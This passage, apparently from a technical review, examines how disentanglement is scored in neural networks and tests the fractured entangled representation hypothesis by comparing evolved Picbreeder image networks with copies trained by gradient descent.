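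C is more worrying because it has a perfect *D* even though sweeping one of its mouth controls produces a lopsided face. The dataset contains no lopsided faces, so it has no examples of the two controls varying separately. MIG and completeness do fall, because two dimensions carry information about the mouth, but they would also fall if the second dimension were a harmless copy that the generator ignored.

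### Known failures

*D* can be too low for a nearly clean dimension. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) points out that the entropy in the formula is large when a dimension reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, and gives an example of a representation that meets the paper's own criterion but scores only 0.6. Similarly, with ten factors, a dimension that has 82% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the other nine gets *Dᵢ* = 0.62.

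*D* can also be far too high. Joshi and colleagues tested scores on latent vectors built directly from known factors, without training any network, so any failure had to come from the score. *D* stayed perfect even when the vector had lost nine of the ten factors, because the remaining dimension encoded a single factor and *D* measures only how close dimensions come to doing that. Informativeness is meant to reveal such losses, but papers often report *D* alone.

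Correlated factors cause a different problem. If people with wide heads nearly always have open mouths, any mixture of the two properties correlates strongly with both. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC could reach 0.97 for mixed vectors in this situation, while *D* fell for vectors that separated the factors correctly.

Large latent vectors are also a problem, because some of their dimensions will match a factor by luck. Joshi and colleagues show that the MCC of random vectors grows roughly as √(2 ln *L* / *n*), where *L* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the number of samples. With 1,000 dimensions and 100 samples, random vectors would get an MCC of about 0.37. None of the scores they tested passed all their checks.

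### Reading a factor and controlling it

All the scores so far depend on an encoder. They measure whether someone could read a factor from a latent dimension, but an editor needs to know what happens to the picture when that dimension changes. The two questions have the same answer if the encoder exactly reverses the generator and the dataset covers every combination of control values. Generator C's dataset doesn't cover every combination, and real encoders usually reverse the generator only approximately. CPPNs have neither an encoder nor a latent vector, so these scores can't be applied to them.

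Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, intervene on the generator instead. They replace the value of one latent dimension, decode the new vector into a picture, encode that picture again, and record which dimensions have changed. When labels are available, they use only replacement values that correspond to a change in a single factor, which gives a table of each dimension's effect on each factor. To compute their Causal Disentanglement Score, they add up each dimension's largest effect, divide by the sum of all effects, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

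In one β-VAE with 24 latent dimensions, trained on rendered 3D shapes, the DCI importances linked dimension 4 to the object's scale, but interventions showed that dimension 20 mainly controlled it. Changing dimension 20 also changed dimension 4 in the re-encoded picture, but not the other way around. Someone who relied on the DCI table to adjust scale would therefore have changed the wrong dimension. The two tables otherwise mostly matched, though the interventions were measured through the same encoder, so they are not a fully independent check.

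A larger disagreement comes from language models. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two small language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *D* was high, so most features seemed to represent a single concept. But when they raised the feature most correlated with a concept, many other concepts changed as well.

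They measured this with a table *S*, in which *Sᵢⱼ* is the size of the change in concept *j* after steering the feature for concept *i*. The selectivity of a feature is

*Sᵢᵢ* / Σⱼ *Sᵢⱼ*,

where the sum leaves out concept *i* and its alternatives (for "positive sentiment", it leaves out negative and neutral). A matching score, independence, divides *Sᵢᵢ* by the effects that the other features have on concept *i*. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. (The sum covers several concepts, so the intended change could still be the largest single one.)

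The size of the intervention may explain part of this result, because Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data. In their other main finding, steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This held at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, so it is harder to attribute to the size of the intervention. Two features can therefore each change several concepts without interfering with each other.

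### How well the scores agree

Scores often agree on the direction of a large change. Leeb and colleagues trained eight VAEs with different penalty strengths and two sizes of latent vector. At each size, their own score, *D*, MIG and IRS, which also measures the effects of interventions, all rose steadily with the penalty.

Rankings of closely matched models are less consistent across scores. In the same table, the 24-dimensional VAE with a penalty of 4 is slightly ahead of the 12-dimensional VAE with a penalty of 8 on *D* (0.67 against 0.66) and on the causal score (0.72 against 0.71), but behind it on IRS (0.57 against 0.63) and MIG (0.17 against 0.21). A paper that reported only one of these scores could favor either model, depending on which score it used.

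The scores can also give very different values for the same networks. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained an existing diffusion autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a generator that removes noise step by step, from ten random starting points. The average scores were 0.92 on the FactorVAE score, 0.83 on DCI disentanglement and 0.22 on MIG. After a change to the training loss, they rose to 0.97, 0.93 and 0.40. The networks trained before that change could have been reported as either 92% or 22% disentangled, depending on the score. The gap between their FactorVAE score and MIG resembles that of the 30° generator, but their high *D* means that a simple rotation can't fully explain it.

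These scores seem reasonable for comparing similar models on the same dataset, preferably with several used together. They are poor evidence that a model is disentangled in any absolute sense.

### Scores without labels

**Perceptual path length** came with StyleGAN, a well-known image generator. The experimenter picks two random latent vectors, takes a point *z*(*t*) on the path between them, and moves a tiny distance ε along the path. The score is the average of

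*d*(*g*(*z*(*t*)), *g*(*z*(*t* + ε))) / ε²,

where *d* measures how different two pictures look, using the features of an image-recognition network. A low value means that pictures change smoothly. The idea is that an entangled latent space has abrupt changes along the way, for example when something appears halfway that is in neither of the end pictures.

Smoothness is useful, but it is different from separate control. B is A with its axes rotated. If the latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, rotating the axes changes neither the distribution nor the path lengths, so A and B have exactly the same perceptual path length.

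**Traversal variance** is much closer to an ordinary sweep. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) encode an input, sweep one latent dimension and decode the result at each step. They calculate the variance of each output feature (a pixel in an image or a column in a table) over the sweep. Averaging over many inputs gives one row of variances per latent dimension. They usually train the network ten times, match up the corresponding dimensions and average again.

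Their separation index compares these rows. If *Aₖᵢ* is the entry for dimension *k* and feature *i*, the central part is

Σ |*Aₖᵢ* − *Aⱼᵢ*| / Σ (*Aₖᵢ* + *Aⱼᵢ*),

with both sums running over all features and all pairs of dimensions *k* and *j*. This is 1 if no two dimensions affect the same feature and 0 if they all affect every feature equally. Lang and colleagues multiply it by two corrections. One is the share of features with at least one large entry, and the other lowers the index if a few dimensions account for most of the variance.

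Suppose the toy generators output a table with three columns for the opening of the left half of the mouth, the opening of the right half, and head width. B scores 0, as it should. In A, one dimension changes both mouth columns and the other changes head width. The dimensions don't overlap, but the mouth dimension accounts for two thirds of the variance, so the correction for uneven use reduces the index to 0.8. In C, each dimension changes its own column and the index is 1. C, the fractured generator, scores higher than A, which has the better control, because the index doesn't account for the fact that the two halves of a mouth belong together.

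Images have the opposite problem, because separate factors can change the same pixels. An object's colour and size do this, so a generator with a perfect control for each would still have overlapping rows. This may partly explain why Lang and colleagues' best index was only 0.18 on handwritten digits and 0.12 on photographs of faces, compared with over 0.9 on synthetic tables.

Lang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the index moves together with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores on synthetic tables. On the 15-column table, the β-VAE model had by far the lowest index of six models on the version for known factors (0.41, with the next lowest at 0.66), but the third-highest FactorVAE score. Agreement was better on the 100-column table. They call the index a non-causal proxy, which seems right.

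### The compositional score for weight sweeps

The scores above are about latent dimensions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* offers one for weights, which it uses to compare CPPNs that have been trained and pruned in different ways. The procedure goes through every non-zero weight, adds a fixed amount δ to it, redraws the picture, and asks a vision-language model whether the picture still shows the same object. The compositional score is

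*N*_comp / *N*_≠0,

the number of weights that pass divided by the number of non-zero weights. The step δ is 0.5 for Picbreeder pictures and 1.0 for others, and the judge is a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking.

This score takes little compute, needs no list of factors and covers every weight, which avoids the problem of hand-picked sweeps. A network whose picture breaks down whenever one weight changes will score badly, so the score does measure how robust the picture is. But the paper interprets the result as evidence of reusable, meaningful parts.

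A weight with no effect always passes. Suppose a CPPN has 20 non-zero weights and 5 of them pass, for a score of 25%. Adding a neuron with 80 non-zero incoming weights and no outgoing connection leaves the picture and all the useful controls unchanged, but 85 of 100 weights now pass, so the score rises to 85%.

A pass also does not show that only one factor changed. If a weight opens a skull's jaw, widens its head and shrinks its eyes, the result may still be clearly recognisable as a skull. Generator B always produces a recognisable face, so both its controls would pass, just as A's would.

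The judge's instructions create a further difficulty. In the main text, "Yes" means that the object is still recognisable. The prompt printed in the appendix asks whether the second picture shows a meaningful change in content, so there "Yes" means nearly the reverse. The two questions are not exact opposites either, because the prompt counts a changed shape or a missing part as a meaningful change even if the object is still recognisable. There are three ways to read the test:

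| Effect of the weight | Pass = "still recognisable" | Pass = "no meaningful change" | Pass = "meaningful change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | fail |
| Opens the jaw clearly, nothing else | pass | fail | pass |
| Opens the jaw and widens the head | pass | fail | pass |
| Destroys the skull | fail | fail | pass |

The paper presumably counted answers in a way that fits its main text, but the printed prompt doesn't make this clear. The two middle rows are the same in every column, so none of the readings distinguishes a clean control from an entangled one. If a pass means "no meaningful change", a clean and useful control fails and one that does nothing passes.

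The fixed step also makes the test unequal for networks with different typical weights, because adding 0.5 is a large change to a weight of 0.1 and a small one to a weight of 10. The paper acknowledges that the score is imperfect, but defends it because its comparisons of networks agree with visual inspection. This agreement gives some support to the rankings, but much less to the idea that a score of 0.5 means half the weights are meaningful controls.

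The same paper uses a different measure in a side experiment, where small networks combine known stripe patterns. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, the measure squares the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of each pattern, then divides the largest square by their sum. This tests whether a neuron is specific to one factor, but it requires known factors and relies on observed activations without intervening, so it has the same limits as the encoder scores.

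### What a better score would have to measure

A score for weight sweeps should start from a table of effects, like the one Mueller and colleagues built for concepts, with one row per weight and one column per factor. Let *Eᵢₖ* be the average change in factor *k* when weight *i* moves, as a share of that factor's normal range. The table also needs an extra entry, *dᵢ*, for damage, meaning changes that fit none of the factors, such as a lopsided mouth or a broken outline. A simple measure of how clean a weight is would then be

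*sᵢ* = maxₖ *Eᵢₖ* / (Σₖ *Eᵢₖ* + *dᵢ*).

Both of A's controls get 1 and both of B's get 0.5. In C, opening the left half of the mouth by 1 raises the average opening by 0.5 and moves each half 0.5 away from that average. Counting this deviation as damage gives *sᵢ* = 0.5, so the score detects the fracture that *D* missed. Someone who wants to draw crooked smiles would list each half as a factor, and C would then score 1. A weight that destroys the picture gets a value near 0, while weights that do nothing get no value and would be counted separately.

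Besides the average of *sᵢ*, the experimenter should report which factors have at least one clean control, since a network might have 50 for the jaw and none for the eyes. Steps should go in both directions and come in several sizes, and matching them by how much the picture changes would be fairer than matching them by how much the weight changes. Repeating the test along random combinations of weights would show how much the result depends on the choice of basis.

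Measuring the factors is the hardest part. For simple pictures a program can measure jaw opening or symmetry directly, but most others need a judge. In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) do this for video by swapping selected latent dimensions between two clips, decoding the result, and using a classifier or a vision-language model to check each factor separately, including the ones that should have stayed the same. A judge could check changes to weights in the same way, by answering whether the jaw has opened, whether the head has widened, and whether the two sides are still alike. Before relying on the answers, an experimenter would need to compare a sample of them with people's answers, and include some unchanged pictures to see how often the judge reports a change that isn't there.

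## Two networks that draw the same picture and respond differently to sweeps

Two networks that draw the same picture but respond differently to sweeps must differ internally. Kumar and colleagues made three such pairs in work released in May 2025 and revised in October 2026. In each pair, a Picbreeder network draws a skull, a butterfly or an apple, and a second network was trained by gradient descent to copy that picture.

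Kenneth Stanley, one of the four authors, said in an August 2025 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Ken Stanley on the AI Representation Problem*, that they came across the contrast unexpectedly and looked for an explanation afterwards. Results that suggest a hypothesis are a weak test of it, so repeating the experiment matters more than usual here.

### Rewriting the evolved network in layers

Picbreeder networks have irregular wiring. A neuron near the inputs may feed both its immediate neighbour and a neuron close to the output. Kumar and colleagues first kept the skull network's connections, replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it to draw the skull again. Training got stuck in a poor solution from each of three random starting points.

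They therefore rewrote each evolved network as a conventional layered one, in which every neuron receives connections from all the neurons in the previous layer and from nowhere else. The procedure, which they call layerization, performs exactly the same computation as the original:

1. Sort the neurons so that each comes after all the neurons that feed it, and place neurons that don't depend on each other in the same layer.
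2. For each neuron, find the last layer that needs its value.
3. Where a connection skips layers, add "identity" neurons that pass the value on unchanged. If a neuron in layer 2 feeds one in layer 7, identity neurons in layers 3 to 6 carry its value.
4. Copy the evolved weights across, and give every connection that the original lacked a weight of zero.

This produces the smallest layered network that can hold the whole computation. Many of its hidden images are repeats because of the identity neurons. The layered skull network has only 24 distinct hidden images.

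### Training the copy

To make the copy, Kumar and colleagues kept the layered architecture, including the function that each neuron applies, and discarded the evolved weights. They drew new weights at random, with smaller values for neurons that have more inputs. They then trained the network to minimise the average squared error

*L* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖*f*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *dᵢ*) − (*hᵢ*, *sᵢ*, *vᵢ*)‖²,

where the sum runs over all *N* = 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels and (*hᵢ*, *sᵢ*, *vᵢ*) is the colour that the evolved network gives to pixel *i*. Training took 100,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.003 for the skull and butterfly and 0.0003 for the apple. Kumar and colleagues call the method stochastic gradient descent, but each step used every pixel, so the only randomness was in the starting weights.

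The error fell smoothly for all three pictures, and the copies look the same as the originals. (Training checked the match only at these pixels. A CPPN can also draw the points in between, where the two networks might differ.)

The evolved weights are one possible setting of the layered architecture, so the space that gradient descent searched contained a well-organised solution, but gradient descent found a different one.

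However, the two networks also differ in their wiring. The evolved network has a weight of zero on most of its possible connections, while the copy started with random weights on all of them, so sparse wiring might explain part of the contrast. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* reports a partial test that preserved the weights that encode the evolved wiring, drew the others at random and trained the network with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. Many of the hidden images became left-right symmetric, although the result depended heavily on the training settings. The wiring probably matters, but it did not reliably produce an organised network.

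### The skull, the butterfly and the apple

In the evolved skull network, one weight controls how wide the mouth opens without changing the rest of the face. Another makes the skull wink, which disturbs the symmetry smoothly and only around one eye. Most other sweeps change both sides together, and the image is still recognisable as a skull.

In the trained copy, sweeps almost always break the symmetry. The two sides distort in unrelated ways, and the result is nothing like a wink. Kumar and colleagues say that all the weights in this network cause similarly meaningless changes.

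Sweeps of the evolved network change the butterfly in recognisable ways while keeping the wings matched. Sweeps of the copy frequently damage the picture and make the wings differ. This is a weaker claim than the one about the skull, since some of the copy's weights may not have these effects.

The evolved network that draws the apple has separate weights for the background, the body of the apple and the stem, including one that only swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the copy, some sweeps produce a recognisable change, but other parts of the picture change with it. When the apple changes size, the stem changes too, and the stem's colour changes with the background's colour.

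The apple is the best evidence of entanglement. The skull and butterfly results are mainly about symmetry, so they show that the copies are fractured, but they are weaker evidence about whether the copies could control different properties independently.

Kumar and colleagues chose the printed sweeps to show both kinds of network "in their best light". This is less of a problem for the copy than for the evolved network, because the claim about the copy is negative. Choosing the copy's best sweeps makes that claim more convincing, if they really were the best. Readers can check this against the full set of sweeps.

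Visual judgement is a more serious weakness. For the skull and butterfly, it would be easy to measure asymmetry as the average of

|*I*(*x*, *y*) − *I*(−*x*, *y*)|

over all pixels, where *I* is the brightness of the picture. The skull is slightly asymmetric to begin with, so the relevant figure is how much this average rises during a sweep. Plotting that rise for every weight would deal with selection and visual judgement together, at least as far as symmetry is concerned. The steps would have to change the two pictures by similar amounts, because the same change in a weight may barely affect one network and wreck the other.

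*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* does provide numbers for the same three pictures, using its score based on a vision-language model. The researchers used three standard pruning methods to remove most of the weights from gradient-trained networks. All of the pruned networks scored 0 on all three pictures, meaning that no weight passed. This only weakly supports the claim that gradient-trained networks are fragile, because the score is hard to interpret and pruning may itself add fragility. The output depends more on each weight that remains, so changing one is likely to do more damage than in the unpruned network.

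Three pictures are also a small sample, and people selected them twice, first on Picbreeder and then for the paper. Not every Picbreeder network is so well organised, as "Dolphin" shows. The comparison is therefore between unusually well-organised evolved networks and ordinary trained ones. A single pair would be enough to prove that a badly organised network can draw a perfect picture, but this comparison can't show how large the average difference is between Picbreeder networks and those trained by gradient descent.

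Sheppard and colleagues repeated the butterfly comparison in 2026 with the same layered architecture and 50,000 steps of Adam. The trained network's hidden images were again irregular and often asymmetric. Two of the four researchers, Joel Lehman and Stanley, had also worked on the original paper, so this repetition is only partly independent.

### Inside the two networks

The hidden images help explain why the sweeps differ. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones. Some neurons draw the overall outline, and others draw the eyes, nose or mouth. In the copy, the hidden images remain lopsided through all 12 layers before the output, and only the finished picture is symmetric. Many of these hidden images contain fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

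The networks in the other pairs differ in similar ways. The butterfly copy builds its left and right wings separately. The evolved apple network draws the stem and the body in different neurons and combines them later, while nearly every neuron in the copy mixes them.

The random starting weights probably explain much of this. Suppose that a neuron in the first layer applies the Gaussian function to

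*u* = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *w*₃*d*.

The height *y* and the distance *d* are the same on both sides of the picture, but *x* changes sign. If all three weights are random, the neuron's image is lopsided from the start. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the final colours. The neuron's image can stay lopsided without adding to that error if other neurons cancel the asymmetry.

For the same reason, I would not read much into the number of distinct images. Random weights give nearly every neuron in the copy its own pattern before training, so a high count is not separate evidence of fracture.

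The network could easily have represented the symmetry once, instead of learning each side separately. If every weight leaving *x* were zero, the network would depend only on *y* and *d*, and its picture would be perfectly symmetric. It could still place an eye anywhere, because *y* and *d* together determine how far a pixel is from the vertical centre line. A few weak connections from *x* could then add the skull's small asymmetries. The training objective didn't favor this solution over one in which the two sides happen to match.

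Kumar and colleagues put more emphasis on the order in which features appeared, because the skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull.

The disorder might have come from mixing Gaussian, sine and other functions in one layer, which few modern networks do. As a control, Kumar and colleagues trained standard layered networks in which every hidden neuron applies the same common function, ReLU(*u*) = max(0, *u*). The hidden images were still disorganised. Those of the skull contained recognisable skull shapes covered in erratic fine patterns, which cancelled out by the final image. The butterfly's images were often asymmetric, and the apple's showed no clear separation of parts.

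So the mixture of functions can't be the only cause. The early layers of a ReLU network need some care, though, because even a well-organised one may contain lopsided neurons. One way to build a symmetric pattern is to use

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

where each of the two neurons responds on only one side. Disorder in the later layers is better evidence, since by then the network could have combined such pairs.

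### Whether the wrong basis is to blame

One could object that the trained copy has an orderly structure in some basis other than its individual neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first analysis used principal component analysis (PCA) on the vectors of activations at every pixel, one layer of the skull copy at a time. PCA finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Drawing an image for each of these new axes made the copy look slightly more organised, but still far less organised than the evolved network.

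PCA is only one of infinitely many choices, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. It also ranks directions by how much they vary, which doesn't necessarily reflect how meaningful they are. Toy generator B, for example, mixes mouth opening and head width by turning the axes 45°. If its two controls are independent and vary equally, every rotation meets PCA's criterion equally well, so PCA would find the one that separates mouth from head only by chance.

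For symmetry, a stronger argument doesn't depend on any particular rotation. Adding or subtracting symmetric images gives another symmetric image, so if a layer's images were all symmetric in one basis, they would be symmetric in every basis, including that of the individual neurons. The copy has lopsided images, so no choice of axes would make all of its images symmetric, though some directions could still be symmetric.

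The second test was the random-direction sweep described earlier. If *W* is the matrix of weights between two layers, the sweep replaces it with

*W* + *t* *u* *eⱼ*ᵀ,

where *eⱼ* selects a random column *j*, *u* is a random direction of length 1, and *t* runs through a range of values. Besides staying symmetric, the evolved skull changed in sensible ways, while the copy distorted much as it had under single-weight sweeps. (The text of the paper describes these as sweeps of the skull, but the caption names the butterfly.)

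This amounts to sweeping one weight after a random rotation, but the rotation applies to only one side of the matrix, so the column still belongs to one neuron on the other side. A sweep that didn't single out neurons on either side would use *W* + *t* *u* *v*ᵀ, with *v* also random. The difference probably matters little for symmetry, since random mixtures of lopsided images would usually be lopsided too.

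### What random directions can show

The toy generators make it easier to see what these sweeps measure. (A has one control for the mouth and one for head width, B has the same controls turned by 45°, and C has one for each half of the mouth and one for head width.)

Suppose we move all of a generator's controls at once in a random direction. With the same tolerance for lopsided mouths as before, every direction keeps the face symmetric in A and B, but only about 6% of directions do in C.

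We can also count the directions that change almost only one factor, meaning those within 5.7° of a direction that changes only mouth opening or only head width. Along these directions in A and B, one factor changes at most a tenth as much as the other.

| Generator | Directions that keep the face symmetric | Directions that change one factor almost alone | Basis with a clean mouth control |
|---|---|---|---|
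| A | 100% | 13% | the original controls |
| B | 100% | 13% | the controls turned by 45° |
| C | about 6% | 1% | left and right halves moved equally |

Random directions clearly separate C from the other two generators, so they are a good test of whether a network uses one representation of symmetry for both sides. On this test, the evolved skull behaves like A or B, and the copy behaves like C.

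Random sweeps can't distinguish A from B, because rotating a random direction gives another random direction. Even in A, where each factor has its own control, 87% of random directions noticeably change both factors. The sensible random sweeps of the evolved skull are therefore evidence that it is unified, while the evidence that it is factored comes from its single-weight sweeps, such as the one that moves only the mouth.

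A failed random sweep also can't rule out a factored basis. Nearly all random directions in C produce a crooked mouth, but moving C's first two controls by the same amount opens the mouth cleanly. The trained skull network could have a similar direction among its weights, and a few random sweeps would almost certainly miss it.

One could look for such a direction by training the copy a little further on a skull with a wider mouth and recording how the weights change. Finding one would not prove much by itself, because a network with thousands of weights can probably make almost any small change to its picture if enough of them move together. A direction would be more informative if it involved few weights, kept working over a long range, and turned up without anyone supplying a picture of the desired change.

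Many bases can describe a layer's activations, but the neuron basis has a special role in the computation, which is a reason to take individual neurons seriously. Each neuron applies its function separately, so rotating the layer before that step would generally produce a different network.

After these tests, the contrast in symmetry is well supported, but the claim that the copies lack separate controls in every basis is much less certain.

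### The hypothesis and large models

Kumar and colleagues summarize their experiments by writing that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) "exhibits a tendency to produce" fractured entangled representation (FER) "in the absence of any special intervention".

The fractured entangled representation (FER) hypothesis extends this to deep learning in general. It holds that conventional gradient training tends to produce FER even when a network's outputs are right, and that large models may have it too. Kumar and colleagues add that FER may be weakening large models' ability to generalise, create new things and keep learning. A network could have FER without suffering all of these effects, so evidence of FER doesn't establish that they occur.

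The experiment directly supports only a narrow version of the first part, which concerns small networks that each draw one picture. The link to large models is an analogy between the whole picture and everything a language model would do across all possible inputs. If the analogy holds, a model could give excellent answers throughout its training data and still be as disorganised inside as the trained skull network.

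That is possible, but the training data differ in an important way. The skull copy was trained on one skull, whereas a language model is trained on a huge number of examples of a regularity such as addition, which may make a single shared method more worthwhile. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually represents their symmetry once. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* reports that training one network on three different targets made its internal structure worse. The suggested experiment is still a better test because it would use many pictures of the same kind of object.

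Kumar and colleagues also give examples of inconsistent behaviour in language and image models, but behaviour is only suggestive evidence of internal structure. Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence from large models as mixed. Other researchers have found orderly internal representations of counting, colours and the days of the week, but some models still respond erratically to prompt changes that should not matter. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured representations of topics with little data. On The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley said that the extent of the problem in large models is unknown, but he would bet that they have it.

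Stanley also described a common criticism that the tangled structure may be good in some way people don't yet understand. He found this implausible because keeping separate things separate is useful in both engineering and evolution, and he saw no reason why mixing them would be better. His argument is convincing for a network that someone wants to edit or extend, but less convincing for one that only needs to draw one fixed picture, since the skull copy already does that perfectly.

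Sheppard and colleagues, including Stanley, later took a more cautious position. They argue that researchers often describe a network's representations without asking whether they are good, and tend to blame their tools when they can't make sense of those representations. But they accept that a representation can be hard to interpret without being bad, and that nobody yet understands good representation well enough to tell a fractured network from one whose structure is just unfamiliar to us. A sweep can at least show whether the two sides of a skull still match, but researchers don't have an equally clear regularity to check for most of what a language model does.

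## Whether the route of the search decides the structure

The path by which the skull network evolved may explain why it has separate controls. Kumar and colleagues argue that Picbreeder's networks developed simple regularities early and built later features on them, while gradient training optimized directly for the finished picture. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, because the two kinds of network differ in several other ways.

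### From symmetry to a face to a skull

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, print pictures from generations 12, 20, 36, 49 and 74 of the skull's ancestry. The early ones look like a crescent, a doughnut or a dish, and nobody would guess that a skull was coming. According to Kumar and colleagues, left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull. Their argument then runs as follows:

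1. A chance mutation makes the picture symmetric, and a user likes the result enough to breed from it.
2. Later mutations add neurons that receive these symmetric patterns. A neuron that receives only symmetric patterns produces another one.
3. When eyes and a mouth appear, the network therefore draws both sides with the same weights.
4. The mutations that turn the face into a skull adjust these existing parts, so the skull inherits the symmetry.

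Gradient training has no such stages. The network starts from random, mostly lopsided patterns, and each step reduces the error against the finished skull, so it fits the two sides separately. Once the picture matches, the error and its gradient are close to zero, which leaves almost no pressure to merge the two sides. Kumar and colleagues expect that merging them later would take a lot of data or computation, if it is possible at all.

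However, early symmetry helps only if the network represents it once, and here the size of the network matters. Suppose that a picture depends on one hidden neuron,

*G*(*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y*),

where *G* is the Gaussian function. The picture is symmetric only if *w*₁ or *w*₂ is zero, and changing the other weight then keeps it symmetric. With two hidden neurons, the network can also draw

*G*(*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y*) + *G*(−*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y*).

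This sum is symmetric although neither half is, and changing one weight in one neuron breaks the symmetry. A network with a single hidden neuron cannot draw a symmetric picture in this fractured way, and Picbreeder's starting networks had only one hidden neuron. Starting this way makes a unified symmetry more likely but does not guarantee it, because the skull's ancestors probably had more hidden neurons by generation 20.

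Finding symmetry first might therefore do little for a network that starts at full size. The butterfly picture is symmetric, yet its gradient-trained copy still built the wings separately. A network trained to copy a simple symmetric ancestor of the skull could also build the two halves separately.

### Five possible causes

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that other features of Picbreeder may have contributed, and that the importance of its algorithm, NEAT, is not well understood. At least five explanations are worth isolating, each with a different experiment.

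| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed target | Ask some people to breed a particular picture and others to follow their interest | The website, the algorithm and the pool of people |
| Human taste for symmetry | Let a program select pictures for novelty alone | The algorithm and the absence of a target |
| Growth from small networks | Start from networks that already have all their neurons and connections | The selectors and the mutations to weights |
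| Mutation as the search step | Fit the weights by mutation and selection instead of gradient descent | The layered network, its starting weights and the target |
| Functions with built-in symmetry | Breed networks that use only ReLU or sigmoid functions | Everything else |

The comparison between the evolved skull and its copy changed the first four together. It kept the activation functions, so Gaussian neurons can't be sufficient by themselves, but they may still be necessary. The ReLU networks that Kumar and colleagues trained don't settle whether they are, because those networks weren't bred. Even a bred ReLU network would have some symmetry built in, because one of its inputs is the distance from the centre, which is the same at matching points on both sides of the picture.

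People tend to find symmetry beautiful, as Kumar and colleagues note. Users would therefore probably pick a symmetric picture when one appeared and reject offspring that had lost the symmetry. If so, the symmetry persisted partly because people kept choosing it.

Mutation could have its own effect on structure, because it tests slightly altered copies of a network. If 30% of a network's mutations give an acceptable picture, a user who sees 15 offspring will find at least one good one in more than 99% of generations. If only 1% are acceptable, the figure falls to 14%, and the user will probably get bored. This selection favours networks that survive random changes, even if no user ever thinks about a network's internal structure. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't try random changes to the weights, so a network can fit the picture perfectly and still be fragile.

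### The same algorithm with a fixed target

Woolley and Stanley came closest to isolating the first cause, 14 years before the skull comparison. They took six pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder and tried to breed them again with the same algorithm, but this time a computer selected the parents by their resemblance to the target picture. They used Picbreeder's network and mutation code and its set of activation functions.

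The computer compared the brightness of each pixel, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, at a resolution of 128 × 128. For a feature with value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the difference was

*d*(*c*, *t*) = 1 − *e*^(−5|*c* − *t*|),

and a picture's fitness was 1 minus the square of the average difference. A run succeeded if fitness exceeded 0.75. (Woolley and Stanley equate this with an average error of 5.75%, which fits the formula without the square. With the square, 0.75 would allow an error of about 14%.) Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

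| Target | Successful runs | Generations: original / new | Functions: original / new | Connections: original / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 1 / 3,774 | 6 / 19.5 | 5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 12 / 3,500 | 7 / 20.3 | 7 / 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 12 / 4,840 | 10 / 18 | 16 / 24 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | 5 / none | 9 / none | 12 / none |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | 90 / none | 25 / none | 75 / none |
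| Skull | 0 of 20 | 74 / none | 23 / none | 57 / none |

The new figures are averages over the successful runs. The successful networks had about 1.5 to 4.7 times as many connections as the originals. A preliminary test showed that the fitness measure could work. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring for the Simple picture and left evolution to find only five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

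NEAT and its networks are unlikely to explain these results, since the same algorithm had produced all six originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute the results to the use of a target. The Eye's first seven generations look nothing like an eye, so a program that rewards resemblance would discard the pictures that led to it. A more accurate measure of resemblance would discard them even more reliably. Woolley and Stanley also argue that such a program rewards any small patch that improves the match, and that each patch adds a little structure, so the picture is assembled piece by piece, without the shared regularities.

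The explanation of the failures is plausible, but the failures are weaker evidence than they seem. A run examined up to 4.5 million pictures without finding the skull, while the skull's direct ancestry involved only about 1,100. But Picbreeder's users bred thousands of pictures without aiming for the skull, and researchers later picked it out as one that had turned out well. Any particular complicated picture is hard to reach, whether or not the search has a target. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch.

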